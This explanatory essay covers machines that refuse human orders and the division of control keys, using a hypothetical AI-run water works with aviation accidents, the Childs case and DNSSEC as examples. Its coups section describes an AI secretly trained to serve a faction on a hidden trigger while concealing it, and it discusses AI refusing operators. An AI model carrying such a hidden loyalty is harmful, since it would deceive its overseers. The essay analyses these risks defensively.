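An operator who may take control from the AI whenever she is uneasy can still give a terrible order. She may type 30 when she means 3.0, or close the wrong valve at four in the morning with six alarms sounding. Very occasionally, an authorized operator wants to do harm. For example, a night-shift operator with a grudge may have a valid card and code and ten years' knowledge of the pipes.

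An identity check won't stop an authorised operator from committing sabotage, because he is who he claims to be. Only a check on the order itself can do that. Supporters of machines that refuse orders therefore argue that some orders should fail no matter who gives them, even the chief engineer or the mayor. The same check catches honest mistakes, which are presumably much more common than sabotage. It works in a fraction of a second at any hour, and it doesn't depend on a junior employee being willing to contradict the manager.

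### Interlocks and voting sensors

Plants have long used interlocks to block orders in this way. An interlock is a rule that makes an order conditional on the state of the equipment. At the water works, the dosing pump will not run unless a flow meter shows water moving in the outlet main. Without the interlock, if somebody stopped the main pumps, the dosing pump could go on adding its usual 100 milligrams of chlorine a second, putting 60 grams into still water in ten minutes. If that stretch of pipe holds 2,000 litres, the concentration would reach 30 milligrams per litre, and the nearest houses would get that water when the main pumps restarted.

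The safety system, with its chlorine limit of 4 milligrams per litre, goes further than an interlock because it acts without waiting for an order. But with only one sensor, it misses a real overdose if the sensor reads low and cuts off the town's chlorine for no reason if it reads high.

Engineers often deal with this by fitting three sensors and having the safety system act when at least two of them exceed the limit, which they call two-out-of-three voting. If each sensor fails independently with probability *p*, the chance that two or more fail together is

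3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

Suppose each sensor has a 1 per cent chance of missing a real overdose and a 2 per cent chance of reporting a false one.

| Sensors | Misses a real overdose | Stops the pump needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1% | 2% |
| Two, either can stop the pump | 0.01% | 3.96% |
| Two, both must agree | 1.99% | 0.04% |
| Three, any two must agree | 0.03% | 0.12% |

As with the card and the telephone code, adding a second sensor makes one error rarer but the other more common, while adding a third makes both much rarer. Taking the median of the three readings has the same effect, since the median is above 4 exactly when at least two readings are.

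The figures in the table are correct only if the sensors fail independently. If the same slime coats all three, they may all give the same false reading. Suppose a tenth of the missed overdoses come from a cause that affects every sensor at once. These shared failures alone cause a miss 0.1 per cent of the time, which raises the total to about 0.12 per cent, four times the figure in the table. Using sensors of different makes, in different places, cleaned on different days, would protect the town better than adding a fourth of the same model. These figures also depend on nobody having tampered with the safety system, which attackers have tried to do.

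### Hard and soft limits in aircraft

Airliners offer the best evidence on refusal, because manufacturers have built it in to different degrees and investigators publish what went wrong. An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, angles and loads within which it flies safely. One of those angles is the angle of attack, at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If it grows too large, the wing stalls and loses lift.

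On an Airbus A330, the pilot's sidestick sends a request to flight computers, which move the control surfaces. In normal operation, the computers keep the angle of attack within a set limit, however hard the pilot pulls. After certain faults, they switch to a simpler mode with fewer protections. Boeing has traditionally given the pilot the final say. Its 777 also has computers between the pilot and the control surfaces. The controls grow heavier as the aircraft nears a limit, but a pilot who pulls hard enough can go past it.

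The argument for the hard limit is that a frightened pilot who sees a hillside ahead can pull the stick all the way back and get close to the wing's best climb, without having to judge how near the wing is to stalling. The argument for the soft limit is that the designers can't have foreseen everything, and a pilot about to hit another aircraft might reasonably prefer to overstress the wings. The water works faces the same choice when its PLC receives a dose above 3. The PLC can reject the number, or make the operator confirm it twice and then comply.

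### Pilots saved from flying into the ground

The clearest benefit comes from American fighters. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, predicts an F-16's path, compares it with a stored terrain map and pulls the aircraft up if it is about to crash. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* puts the figures at 13 and 12. Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) attributes 26 per cent of F-16 losses but 75 per cent of pilot deaths to flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground. The laboratory thinks the system can prevent 98 per cent of those deaths.

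The laboratory and Lockheed Martin developed the system together, so both have an interest in the count, and neither says how often the system pulled up needlessly. But the individual cases are hard to dismiss. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a trainee who lost consciousness under high acceleration before the system pulled his aircraft away from the ground.

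That trainee wasn't giving any orders, which limits what his rescue shows about machines that refuse them. Auto GCAS mostly steps in when the pilot has passed out, lost track of which way is up or fixated on a target, so it seldom overrules a considered decision. Its designers also limited its authority. Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighter units, says the system must activate only when a ground collision would otherwise follow, and Defence Blog reports that the pilot can override it.

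### Qantas 72

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when one of its three air data units began sending brief false readings. These units supply the flight computers with speed, altitude and angle of attack. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), reconstructs what followed in fractions of a second.

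The autopilot disconnected itself and the captain took manual control. Two minutes later, the nose dropped abruptly. He pulled back on the sidestick at once, but the stick had no effect on the aircraft's pitch for about 1.8 seconds. The drop threw people around the cabin and injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. Less than three minutes later, the nose dropped again, less violently, and the stick had no effect for about 2.8 seconds.

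The other two units worked normally throughout, so a simple median would have ignored the false readings. Airbus had a sensible reason for not using one. The aircraft has one angle-of-attack sensor on its left side and two close together on its right. When it slips sideways, the two on the right can both be wrong, which would make the median wrong too. The computers therefore averaged sensor 1 on the left with sensor 2 on the right, and used all three readings to check for errors.

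If either sensor's reading was too far from the median, the computers held the last good average for 1.2 seconds. If the bad reading lasted more than one second, they rejected that unit for the rest of the flight. If it was shorter, they assumed it was over and took a new average after the 1.2 seconds without comparing the sensors again. On flight 72, a second false reading was present at that moment. The computers averaged a false 50.6 degrees with a true 2.3, got about 26, and pushed the nose down to prevent a stall that wasn't happening. A further check would have turned off the stall protection for any value above 30 degrees, but averaging had brought the false reading below that limit.

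The captain couldn't get around this by flying by hand, because the protection sits between the stick and the control surfaces whether the autopilot is on or off. The ATSB found that the crew could have prevented the first drop only by switching off the air-data part of the faulty unit. But A330 crews handle faults by following messages on a screen, and none of the messages included that step. The screen filled with other faults, and the crew couldn't silence the chimes and false stall warnings that came with them. The investigators thought it unreasonable to expect any crew to find the right switch in two minutes.

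Airbus sent out a new procedure within days. In December 2008 the same fault appeared on another Qantas A330. Its crew turned off the air data after 28 seconds, using a switch that the first crew also had but had not been told about.

Flight 72 was the only case in more than 28 million flight hours in which such false data moved an A330 or A340 against its pilots' wishes. Nobody can count the stalls the protection prevented in those hours, because a flight that doesn't stall leaves nothing to investigate. Below 500 feet, where a mistake would be worst, Airbus had made the stall protection wait for two seconds of high readings before acting, long enough for the computers to reject a faulty unit. After the accident, Airbus kept the protection but rewrote the calculation, removing the 1.2-second hold.

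### The 737 MAX

Boeing has traditionally left the pilot in charge, but the two 737 MAX crashes suggest that company philosophy alone does not ensure this. The plane's larger engines tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack, so Boeing added a function called MCAS, which brought the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the American accident investigators at the NTSB, MCAS worked only when the autopilot was off and the flaps were fully retracted. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with an electric trim switch on the control wheel, but MCAS tilted the stabiliser again if the angle of attack still read high five seconds later.

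MCAS didn't strictly refuse the pilots' orders, because the aircraft carried them out before MCAS undid them. The AI at the water works similarly replaces the operator's chlorine dose every five minutes. MCAS also acted on only one sensor. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* records that Indonesia's transport safety committee listed this as one of nine contributing factors.

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Its left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than its right one. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that the left sensor was a replacement, which a repairer had calibrated badly. After MCAS first pushed the nose down, the crew extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS inactive. They can hardly have known this, since pilots had heard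 little or nothing about MCAS before the accident. When they retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew used the trim switches to counter each push, but they only partly countered the last few.

A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault on its previous flight. After several pushes, their captain moved two switches marked STAB TRIM CUTOUT, which disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor, and the crew flew on to their destination, adjusting the stabiliser by hand. The disconnect worked, but nobody recorded its use in the maintenance log, which the Indonesian committee also listed as a contributing factor.

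By the time Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off on 10 March 2019, Boeing had told every operator about MCAS. According to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, pilots had received written instructions for countering it but no formal training. The NTSB found that the left sensor read 59 degrees higher than the right one, most likely because a bird had knocked off its vane. The crew used the cutout switches, which stopped MCAS but also disconnected the pilots' own electric trim. The stabiliser stayed close to where MCAS had put it, and the nose was still heavy. The Ethiopian inquiry, quoted by FlightGlobal, called the force needed to trim by hand and keep climbing "unbearable". The captain called "Put them up", apparently meaning the switches. The electric trim came back and so did MCAS, which pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

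Investigators disagree about how much of this was avoidable. The NTSB argued that the existing procedures would have allowed the crew to recover. According to AIN (2022), it reasoned that the forces would have stayed manageable if the pilots had used the electric trim to level the aircraft before moving the cutout switches, and that their failure to reduce thrust made matters worse. That may well be right, but it means the disconnect was safe only if the crew did something else first, while a warning shook the control column and their instruments gave conflicting readings. A smooth transfer to manual control at the water works has the same fault.

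Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted MCAS movement, trim against it at once and follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser. It tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, but didn't simulate a failed sensor, so the test pilots never faced the column shaker and the airspeed and altitude alerts that came with one. On all three flights, the crews didn't respond as Boeing had assumed. The crew of Flight 72 had the same difficulty, because the broken sensor that caused the aircraft to act wrongly also set off alarms that made it hard to see why.

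### When a refusal is tolerable

Some simple arithmetic helps to separate the rescued F-16 pilots from the passengers of the 737 MAX. Let *m* be the share of blocked orders that really were mistaken or malicious. Let *H* be the harm that such an order would have done, and *R* the harm of blocking an order that was right. On average, a rule that refuses orders does more good than harm when

*m* × *H* > (1 − *m*) × *R*

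If 95 of every 100 orders for a chlorine dose above 3 are typing errors, blocking all such orders is worthwhile unless blocking a good order is more than 19 times as harmful as letting an error through. If the engineers lowered the limit to 1.2, perhaps only 10 of every 100 blocked orders would be errors, and the rule would be worthwhile only if letting an error through were more than nine times as harmful as blocking a good order.

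This is why the rule should be narrow and fixed. A narrow rule blocks only orders that are nearly always wrong, which keeps *m* high. If the rule is also fixed, staff can learn it before the emergency and engineers can test it. The rule should also limit how much the machine may do. A safety system that cuts off the chlorine does so once and then waits for a person, whereas MCAS could push the nose down again every time the pilots corrected it.

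The machine also needs independent sensors, because even a good rule blocks the wrong orders when a reading is false. Both MAX aircraft had a second sensor that disagreed widely with the first, but MCAS did not compare them. When sensors disagree and there is no majority, the machine should usually stop intervening and tell the operator. Even three sensors may not be enough. On Flight 72, two of the three were correct, but the software still accepted false readings from the third. Airbus had used methods that were advanced for the early 1990s, but it didn't test for false readings 1.2 seconds apart because nobody had thought of that case.

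Finally, operators must have a disconnect that they know about, since it reduces *R*. A wrongful refusal that lasts 28 seconds does much less damage than one that lasts the rest of the flight. The accidents suggest that the alarm for a refusal should name the switch that ends it. They also suggest that the switch should remove the machine's veto without removing the operator's own tools, and leave the process in a condition that a person can handle. At the water works, this might be a key switch that lifts the dose limit on one isolated stretch of pipe for an hour, so that staff can disinfect it.

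A night-shift operator who has a grudge and knows where the key is can use a disconnect to override the machine's refusal. Some plants can avoid this problem by building the refusal into the equipment. A dosing pump too small to deliver a dangerous dose needs no sensor or rule, and has nothing for the operator to switch off. Where that isn't possible, the plant can require a second person for the few disconnects that could poison somebody, and accept that those will be slower to use.

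### Orders from the wrong person

Interlocks and flight protections work the same way whoever gives the order. Yet some orders are proper from one person and criminal from another. Closing the valve that feeds the town's northern district is routine when a crew is repairing a burst main there. If a politician wants it closed because the district voted against him, the operator should refuse, and many would. The politician might instead ask an AI that takes instructions in ordinary language.

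Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter proposed in a 2025 *Fordham Law Review* article that developers design AI agents to refuse illegal actions, even when those actions would serve the people the agents work for. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) summarises their proposal. The argument rests on the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. That law developed on the assumption that human agents have their own duty to obey the law and are answerable for breaking it. An employer who orders an employee to commit a crime therefore risks both her refusal and his own liability. An AI agent with no such duty would be more obedient than the agents the law was designed for.

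The proposal would be easy to apply to a flagrant order such as "poison the northern district", but most orders are less clear-cut. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that many areas of law depend on human concepts such as intent, which don't carry over easily to AI systems. It also notes that an act can be harmless when a person does it but damaging at the speed and scale of a machine. A clerk who cuts off one household for an unpaid bill may be within the law. If an AI with remote valves cut off 5,000 households in a minute, each closure might be equally lawful, but the town would have a public health emergency.

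Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, worry about AI that refuses the wrong people. They consider systems that surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers, and so are much more capable than anything at a water works. Their starting point is close to O'Keefe's. They note in the summary that even dictators today depend on other people, because armies need soldiers and governments need civil servants, who can refuse orders. If AI systems do their work, a leader who controls the systems no longer needs those people's consent.

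One way to gain that control is through a secret loyalty. Someone who helps build a system trains it to serve everyone normally but to favour a particular person or group when it matters, and to hide this. Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI developers audit their systems for such loyalties and share their most advanced systems with several parties. They also advise governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent provider, much like fitting sensors of different makes.

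Audits are worth having, but they may miss a secret loyalty, because the person who plants it can choose a trigger that testers are unlikely to try. Even in the Airbus case, where nobody was hiding anything, the ATSB concluded that no programme of tests could cover every pattern of inputs to the flight control system. The water works can take a simpler precaution by giving the program only flow, pressure and chlorine readings, and letting it write only to the two registers for pump speed and dose. The program then has no information about who is in the control room, which greatly limits what could trigger a secret loyalty, and the two registers limit what it could do.

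### Two officials and one water works

Suppose that on a Friday afternoon the governor of the region declares an emergency, dismisses the town's mayor and sends an administrator to replace her. The mayor says the governor has no power to do this and stays in her office. The works' computers accept both officials' credentials, because nobody has cancelled the mayor's and the governor's staff issued the administrator's that morning. The administrator orders the valve to the northern district closed, saying that the water there is contaminated, but the mayor orders it left open, saying that he wants to punish her supporters. Both send legal opinions, and a court won't hear the case until Monday.

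The more orders engineers can tie to conditions that can be checked, the less often anyone has to ask who is in charge. The works could have an interlock that lets the valve close only if a water test from the district has failed or the pressure there has collapsed. A technician with a test kit could then check the administrator's claim within the hour. The valve should close if the water is bad and stay open if the water is clean and the pressure is normal, whether the administrator is lawfully appointed or an impostor.

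Without the interlock, a law-following AI operating the valve would have to judge whether the governor's decree is valid. That depends on the wording of a statute, whether the situation counts as an emergency, and how a judge will rule in three days. Experienced lawyers would disagree about that. The AI could change nothing until the court rules, but that gives the mayor what she wants, and if the contamination is real, people will drink contaminated water all weekend. It could instead obey whoever holds the most recently issued credentials, but then anyone who can issue credentials can take over the town's water. A governor who has actually seized power may also rewrite the law, and a law-following AI would then obey him.

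If the AI were secretly loyal to the governor, it would close the valve and write a good legal explanation arguing that the decree was valid. An honest system that had concluded the decree was valid would do the same, so the people in the control room couldn't tell which one they had.

In a country with working courts, a court decides who is legitimate, but probably too late for this weekend. Until then, the decision falls to whoever manages the list of credentials or to the company that trained the model, neither of whom the townspeople chose for the job. The company's staff may not have known that they were settling a constitutional dispute in the town.

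A learned judgement of legitimacy does badly against the conditions for fixed rules. "Obey the lawful authority" is a broad rule, and its application may change whenever the supplier retrains the model. Engineers could narrow it, for example by requiring a court order before the valve closes for any reason other than a burst or a failed test. But the protection would then come from the fixed rule rather than the learned judgement.

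Independent evidence is also hard to find, because three copies of the decree from three government offices may all come from the same person. The AI could consult the court registry, the town council and the water regulator, and act only if two of them agreed, but in a coup one group tries to capture all three at once. The disconnect is a worse problem, because a refusal that the administrator can switch off protects nobody from him. But if nobody can switch it off, a wrongful refusal has no remedy, and the town's water supply depends on how the model interprets constitutional law.

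A more modest version of the proposal avoids the last problem. The AI can decline to carry out an order without stopping people from carrying it out themselves. At the water works, it would refuse to close the valve, record who had asked and alert the duty operator, who could still close it by hand. This keeps most of what O'Keefe and his co-authors want, since the AI doesn't take part in the illegal act, and it leaves the operator with the disconnect she already has. It relies on the AI giving up control when she takes it, and whether a capable model would do so needs to be tested experimentally.

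The decision then goes back to a person who may refuse, which is the check that Davidson and colleagues fear losing. An administrator who needs the valve closed by hand has to find somebody willing to close it. This protects less when fewer people work there. If the works has one operator on duty at night, the administrator has only one person to persuade, threaten or replace.

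## The case for dividing the keys among several people

In July 2008, Terry Childs, San Francisco's principal network engineer, was the only person who could administer the city's main computer network, and he refused to give his superiors the passwords. The network, called FiberWAN, linked more than 65 city departments to email, databases and the internet.

An arrangement that depends on one person may fail because that person gives in too easily, as a threatened night operator might, or refuses to give in at all, as Childs did. People who favour dividing the keys want the most serious orders to need several people, chosen so that no one of them can give or block such an order alone.

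### One person with the only key

Childs became the sole key holder gradually, with his manager's knowledge. According to the California Court of Appeal's *People v. Childs* (2013), he and his assistant, Glacier Ybanez, at first both used the network's password. When Ybanez returned from another assignment in the spring of 2007, the passwords had changed, and Childs wouldn't tell him the new ones. Their manager, Herbert Tong, knew the city now depended on one man, but he wanted the network finished and feared Childs would work less if anyone confronted him. When Childs took time off, he left Tong a sealed envelope that he said contained the passwords. Tong returned it unopened to prove he hadn't used them, so he never learned whether they worked.

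Childs also made it harder for anyone to get into the network without him. He kept the core devices' settings only in memory that is wiped when the power goes off, so anyone who restarted a device to reset its password would erase its settings. On 8 July he disabled the ports that let engineers log in at the devices themselves. The next day, when managers told him he was being reassigned and asked for the passwords, he gave them false ones. Police arrested him on 12 July. On 21 July, through his lawyer, he gave the real passwords to the mayor, Gavin Newsom.

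The network ran without an outage for those twelve days, and Childs later used this in his defence. But the city couldn't diagnose faults, change settings or connect new departments, and it postponed maintenance on a building's power supply because a power cut might have wiped the network. It paid outside consultants $646,000. A jury convicted Childs of denying computer services to an authorised user, and the trial court sentenced him to four years in prison and ordered him to repay almost $1.5 million. The appeal court upheld the conviction and the repayment order.

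Childs said he was protecting the network from careless managers, and he was right about some things. His managers had asked him for the passwords while a speakerphone was connected to another office, which three experts at the trial called unwise. CIO's *Sorting out the facts in the Terry Childs case* reports that prosecutors later put passwords for the city's remote-access service into a public court file. The city then changed them all, which locked its own staff out of the service until they reconfigured their computers. A sole key holder may sincerely believe he is defending a system against its owners, and sometimes he will have evidence.

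On 24 March 2015, a cockpit lock designed to stop hijackers kept out the captain of a Germanwings Airbus A320. The *D-AIPX Final Report Presentation* (2016) by the BEA, France's air-accident investigation agency, records that the captain left the cockpit at 9:30:24 and that, 29 seconds later, the co-pilot set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. The buzzer that requests entry sounded at 9:34:31, and somebody began knocking a minute later. The aircraft hit a mountainside in the French Alps at 9:41:06, killing all 150 people on board.

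The cockpit door had an emergency code in case the pilots inside collapsed. According to the BEA, entering the code sounds a buzzer in the cockpit for 15 seconds, then unlocks the door for five seconds. But anyone in the cockpit can cancel this by moving a switch to LOCK, which also disables the keypad for five minutes. The LOCK setting is presumably there because a hijacker could force a flight attendant to reveal the code. It gives whoever is in the cockpit final control of the door, and the designers had assumed that the danger would come from the cabin.

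The investigators considered several ways to let a pilot back into the cockpit, such as a fingerprint reader or a key the pilot takes when leaving. They wrote that "a door cannot address a risk that could be present from both sides," and they judged an attack from the cabin to be the greater threat. They recommended none of the options, because each one weakened the door against attackers or added cost for little benefit.

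European regulators instead advised airlines to keep two crew members in the cockpit at all times. The BEA thought this would make a pilot's suicide harder, since a flight attendant could unlock the door and might interrupt the pilot's fixed state of mind. But it had found earlier cases in which a pilot deliberately crashed an aircraft with another pilot beside him, and it warned that letting an extra person into the cockpit creates its own security risk.

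### Padlocks, trapped keys and launch codes

Factories have divided keys for decades to protect mechanics. OSHA's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*, an American workplace safety rule, sets out the procedure. Before a mechanic reaches into a pump, he shuts it down, disconnects its power at the switch, locks the switch with his own padlock and checks that the pump has no power. The padlock identifies him, and normally only he may remove it. When a crew works on the same pump, each member can hang a personal padlock on a box that contains the key to the main lock. Any one of them can then keep the pump off, because it can't start again until they have all removed their padlocks.

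The weak point is that a mechanic can go home with the key in his pocket. OSHA lets the employer remove his padlock, but only under a procedure written and taught in advance. The employer must verify that the mechanic has left the site, make all reasonable efforts to reach him, and make sure he knows about the removal before he starts work there again. Without this exception, a forgotten key could stop a plant for a weekend, but if the conditions were looser, a foreman in a hurry could start a machine with somebody inside.

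Under the rule, push buttons and selector switches don't isolate a machine, because they only control the power and don't physically block it. The red button at the water works is therefore enough to stop the AI but not to protect a mechanic's hands.

A trapped-key interlock ties a key to the state of the equipment. Suppose a pump's power switch has a lock that holds its key while the switch is on. Turning the switch off frees the key, which also opens the hatch to the pump chamber. The hatch lock then holds the key until somebody closes the hatch. Because there is only one key, nobody can run the pump while the hatch is open. If three pumps share the chamber, an exchange box can hold the hatch key until somebody has inserted all three pump keys. The arrangement needs no power, network or password. A spare key in a manager's drawer defeats it, so the plant has to guard the spare as carefully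 as the chamber.

American nuclear forces divide control so that no single person can use a weapon. Under the two-person rule, two authorised people must be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon, and each must be able to recognise a wrong or unauthorised act by the other. In a missile launch centre, two officers must turn their keys together, at switches too far apart for one person to reach both.

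Permissive action links, which the United States began fitting to nuclear weapons in the early 1960s, are locks that prevent a weapon from being armed until someone enters a code. Higher authorities hold the code and soldiers guard the weapon, so neither group can use it alone.

In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), the political scientist Peter Feaver described the always/never problem, which is that leaders want nuclear weapons that always work when the proper authority gives the order and never work otherwise. A coded lock helps prevent unauthorized use, but it could also block authorized use if an enemy strike killed the people who know the code or cut their communications. Feaver contrasted assertive control, in which leaders keep the means of release to themselves, with delegative control, in which they pass it down to commanders.

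"Always" guards against wrongful refusal and "never" against wrongful acceptance, but the relative importance of the two errors is different at a water works. A nuclear weapon that nobody can fire on an ordinary day does no harm, whereas a dosing pump that nobody can command may be poisoning people or leaving their water untreated. Copying nuclear custody at a water works would therefore put too much weight on "never".

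### Splitting a secret

Padlocks work when everyone can walk up to the same machine, but a password is harder to divide. If all five holders have the whole password, a thief can steal it from any of them. Cutting it into five pieces, one for each holder, means losing the password if any piece is lost, and each stolen piece makes the rest easier to guess.

The cryptographer Adi Shamir found a way around both problems in *How to Share a Secret* (1979). Suppose the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each holder gets a different point on the line. Two points determine a line, so any two holders can draw it and read off the secret. One holder alone can't, because a line through a single point can have any slope. To require three holders, the person setting up the scheme uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine.

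More generally, a k-of-n scheme, in which any *k* of *n* holders must act together, needs a polynomial of degree *k* − 1:

*f*(*x*) = *s* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + … + *a*ₖ₋₁*x*ᵏ⁻¹

Here *s* is the secret and the other coefficients are random. Holder 1 gets *f*(1), holder 2 gets *f*(2), and so on. All arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime larger than the secret.

Suppose the secret is 25, the prime is 31, and any three of five holders should be able to recover the secret. If the random coefficients are 11 and 6, then *f*(*x*) = 25 + 11*x* + 6*x*².

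| Holder | *f*(*x*) before division | Share (remainder after dividing by 31) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 11 |
| 2 | 71 | 9 |
| 3 | 112 | 19 |
| 4 | 165 | 10 |
| 5 | 230 | 13 |

Holders 1, 2 and 3 recover the secret by calculating 3 × 11 − 3 × 9 + 19 = 25. Holders 2, 3 and 4 use different multipliers to get 6 × 9 − 8 × 19 + 3 × 10 = −68, then add 31 three times to reach 25 again. The multipliers come from a standard formula for finding the curve through a set of points, and depend only on which holders take part.

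If only holders 1 and 2 combine their shares, they can work out that the secret is the third holder's share plus 6, minus 31 if the total exceeds 30. The third share could be any number from 0 to 30, so the secret could be too, and the two holders have learned nothing about it. Real schemes use a prime far larger than 31 so that an attacker can't try every number.

The basic scheme has some practical weaknesses. A holder who supplies a false share spoils the result, and the others may be unable to tell who did it. More seriously, once three holders combine their shares, the computer they use has the whole secret and could keep a copy. Secret sharing is therefore better for rebuilding a lost key than for giving daily orders. For those, it's safer to keep the key inside a sealed device that acts only when enough people have inserted their cards.

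### The internet's root key

The best-documented k-of-n scheme protects the domain name system, which turns website and other names into the numerical addresses that computers use. An extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures so that a computer can check that an answer is genuine. Those signatures form a chain that begins with a single root key. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, manages the key through an affiliate that does the work known as IANA.

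IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) uses both methods. Sealed devices hold the key, and activating one takes three of seven smart cards. Each card belongs to a crypto officer, a volunteer with no ties to ICANN, its affiliate or Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone. A different set of outsiders holds seven secret shares of the master key that protects the backups, and rebuilding that key takes five of them. Every smart card has the same PIN, 11223344, which the policy publishes, so the protection comes almost entirely from limiting who can get to the cards.

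APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020), written by one of the officers, explains that their cards stay in deposit boxes inside one safe, while a second safe holds the sealed devices. The officers carry the keys to the boxes, and different people control access to each part. Every three months the officers meet at one of two American sites for a ceremony in which they activate the root key and sign the next set of working keys.

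On 11 February 2020, the day before a ceremony in El Segundo, California, staff set out to replace the ageing locks on both safes. They replaced the first, but the second failed before they could open the safe. Davies (2020), in *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40*, announced the delay and said that ICANN might move the ceremony to its duplicate site in Virginia. Instead, a locksmith drilled into the safe, which took two days rather than the expected few hours. Three crypto officers stayed on until the ceremony took place on the evening of 15 February.

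Having seven officers didn't help when the lock broke, because they all needed the same safe. The failure was harmless because there was a second site, time to spare, and a slow, conspicuous way to break in. A waterworks that locks its emergency keys in one cabinet needs the same precautions, but with six hours of water in its tank, it couldn't wait two days for a locksmith.

Two months later, the pandemic kept the officers from travelling. Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* reports that four of them sent their deposit-box keys to staff, who stood in for them. The Register (2020) notes that the ceremony covered nine months of signatures instead of the usual three, because nobody knew when the next one could be held. According to Domain Incite, signature checks would have started to fail in July if the ceremony had not succeeded.

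Under this arrangement, the staff of a single organisation had enough keys to use the root key without an outsider in the room. ICANN accepted a higher risk of wrongful acceptance for one day to avoid a wrongful refusal that could have affected internet users everywhere. That was probably the right choice. IANA had updated its policy on 7 April to allow signing further ahead, which requires the agreement of two separate operators and approval from the executives of both. But people planning a k-of-n scheme should expect its members to pool their keys in a crisis, and should decide beforehand who may receive them and for how long.

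### How many keys to require

Suppose, in an invented example, that the water works gives keys to five people. In an emergency, each can be reached with probability 0.9, and over a year an attacker gets hold of each person's key with probability 0.02. If the five are independent, the chance that at least *k* of *n* holders are available is

*P* = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = *k* to *n*

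where *p* is the probability for one holder and C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* people from *n*. The same formula gives the attacker's chances when *p* is 0.02.

| Keys required | The holders can assemble them | An attacker can assemble them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.99999 | 0.096 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.9995 | 0.004 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.991 | 0.00008 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.919 | 0.0000008 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.590 | 0.000000003 |

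Raising the requirement from one key to three makes the attacker more than a thousand times less likely to succeed, and the rightful holders can still act in 99 emergencies out of 100. Raising it from three to five further reduces a risk that was already tiny, but leaves the holders unable to act in about four emergencies out of ten. Requiring everybody's agreement is usually a mistake for an urgent order, even though it sounds like the most careful option.

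These results depend heavily on the holders being reachable independently of one another. Suppose all five rely on the same telephone network, which is down in 5 per cent of emergencies. When it works, each can be reached with probability 0.947, so each is still reachable nine times in ten overall. The chance of assembling three keys nevertheless falls from 0.991 to 0.949, which means the holders fail to assemble them in about 5 per cent of emergencies instead of 0.9 per cent. Recruiting fifty more people on the same network would barely help, because none of them could be reached when it is down.

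A shared weakness also helps the attacker. If all five keys are on phones that run the same app, and a malicious update has a one-in-a-thousand chance of stealing every key at once, the attacker's chance of getting three rises to about 0.0011, around 14 times the figure in the table. The works could reduce both problems by giving two holders radios, choosing one holder who lives within walking distance, and using different kinds of key.

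Key holders can also share a weakness. Five town employees who all owe their jobs to the mayor may act like a single key holder when she gives an order. IANA requires its officers to come from separate organisations for a similar reason. The water works might give keys to its duty operator, its chief engineer, an engineer from a neighbouring town, a public health official and perhaps its supplier, though whether the supplier should hold one is a separate dispute.

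### Few keys to stop, several to restart

These keys could be distributed on the principle of the group padlock, which lets any one person keep the machine in its safer condition but requires everybody at risk to agree before it leaves. If stopping the AI returns the water works to conventional control, then one person should be able to stop it, but restarting it should require the agreement of more than one. This is because the fault that worried the operator may still be there, and a manager who misses the AI's savings may be pressing her to switch it back on.

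Stopping the main pumps is different because it can harm people. A second key would prevent a lone saboteur from cutting off the town, but after a chemical spill, polluted water would enter while the operator searched for a colleague. A time limit can help by letting the operator alone pause the pumps for half an hour, which uses roughly a twelfth of the tank's usual supply, and requiring a second person to agree to a longer stop. The PLC would allow only one solo pause per shift, so that a saboteur couldn't pause the pumps repeatedly.

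| Order at the water works | Who must agree |
|---|---|
| Take the AI out of control | Anyone on shift |
| Pause the main pumps for half an hour | The duty operator |
| Keep the main pumps off for longer | The duty operator and one other key holder |
| Return control to the AI | The duty operator and one other key holder |
| Lift the chlorine limit on an isolated pipe | The duty operator and one other key holder |
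| Change the AI's limits or the list of key holders | Any three of the five |

Some emergencies allow only seconds to respond, which is too little time for a group to assemble, so automatic protection has to handle them. The scheme also makes nuisance stops easier. With five people able to stop the AI, an attacker has almost a one in ten chance of getting a key that can stop it, according to the table of probabilities. The attacker might even prefer the plant to be on its fallback, if the plant protects the fallback less carefully. That is a reason to improve the fallback, because being unable to run safely without the AI is a more serious problem than the number of keys.

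### Break-glass access

Even under a sensible scheme, there will someday be an emergency in which the required people can't be reached. Break-glass access is an emergency account or key for such cases, which bypasses the normal permission checks and leaves a record. The name comes from the glass panel over an old fire alarm. At the water works, it could be a password in a sealed, numbered envelope in the control room. Using the password would set off an alarm at the homes of the other key holders, and the works would change the password the next day.

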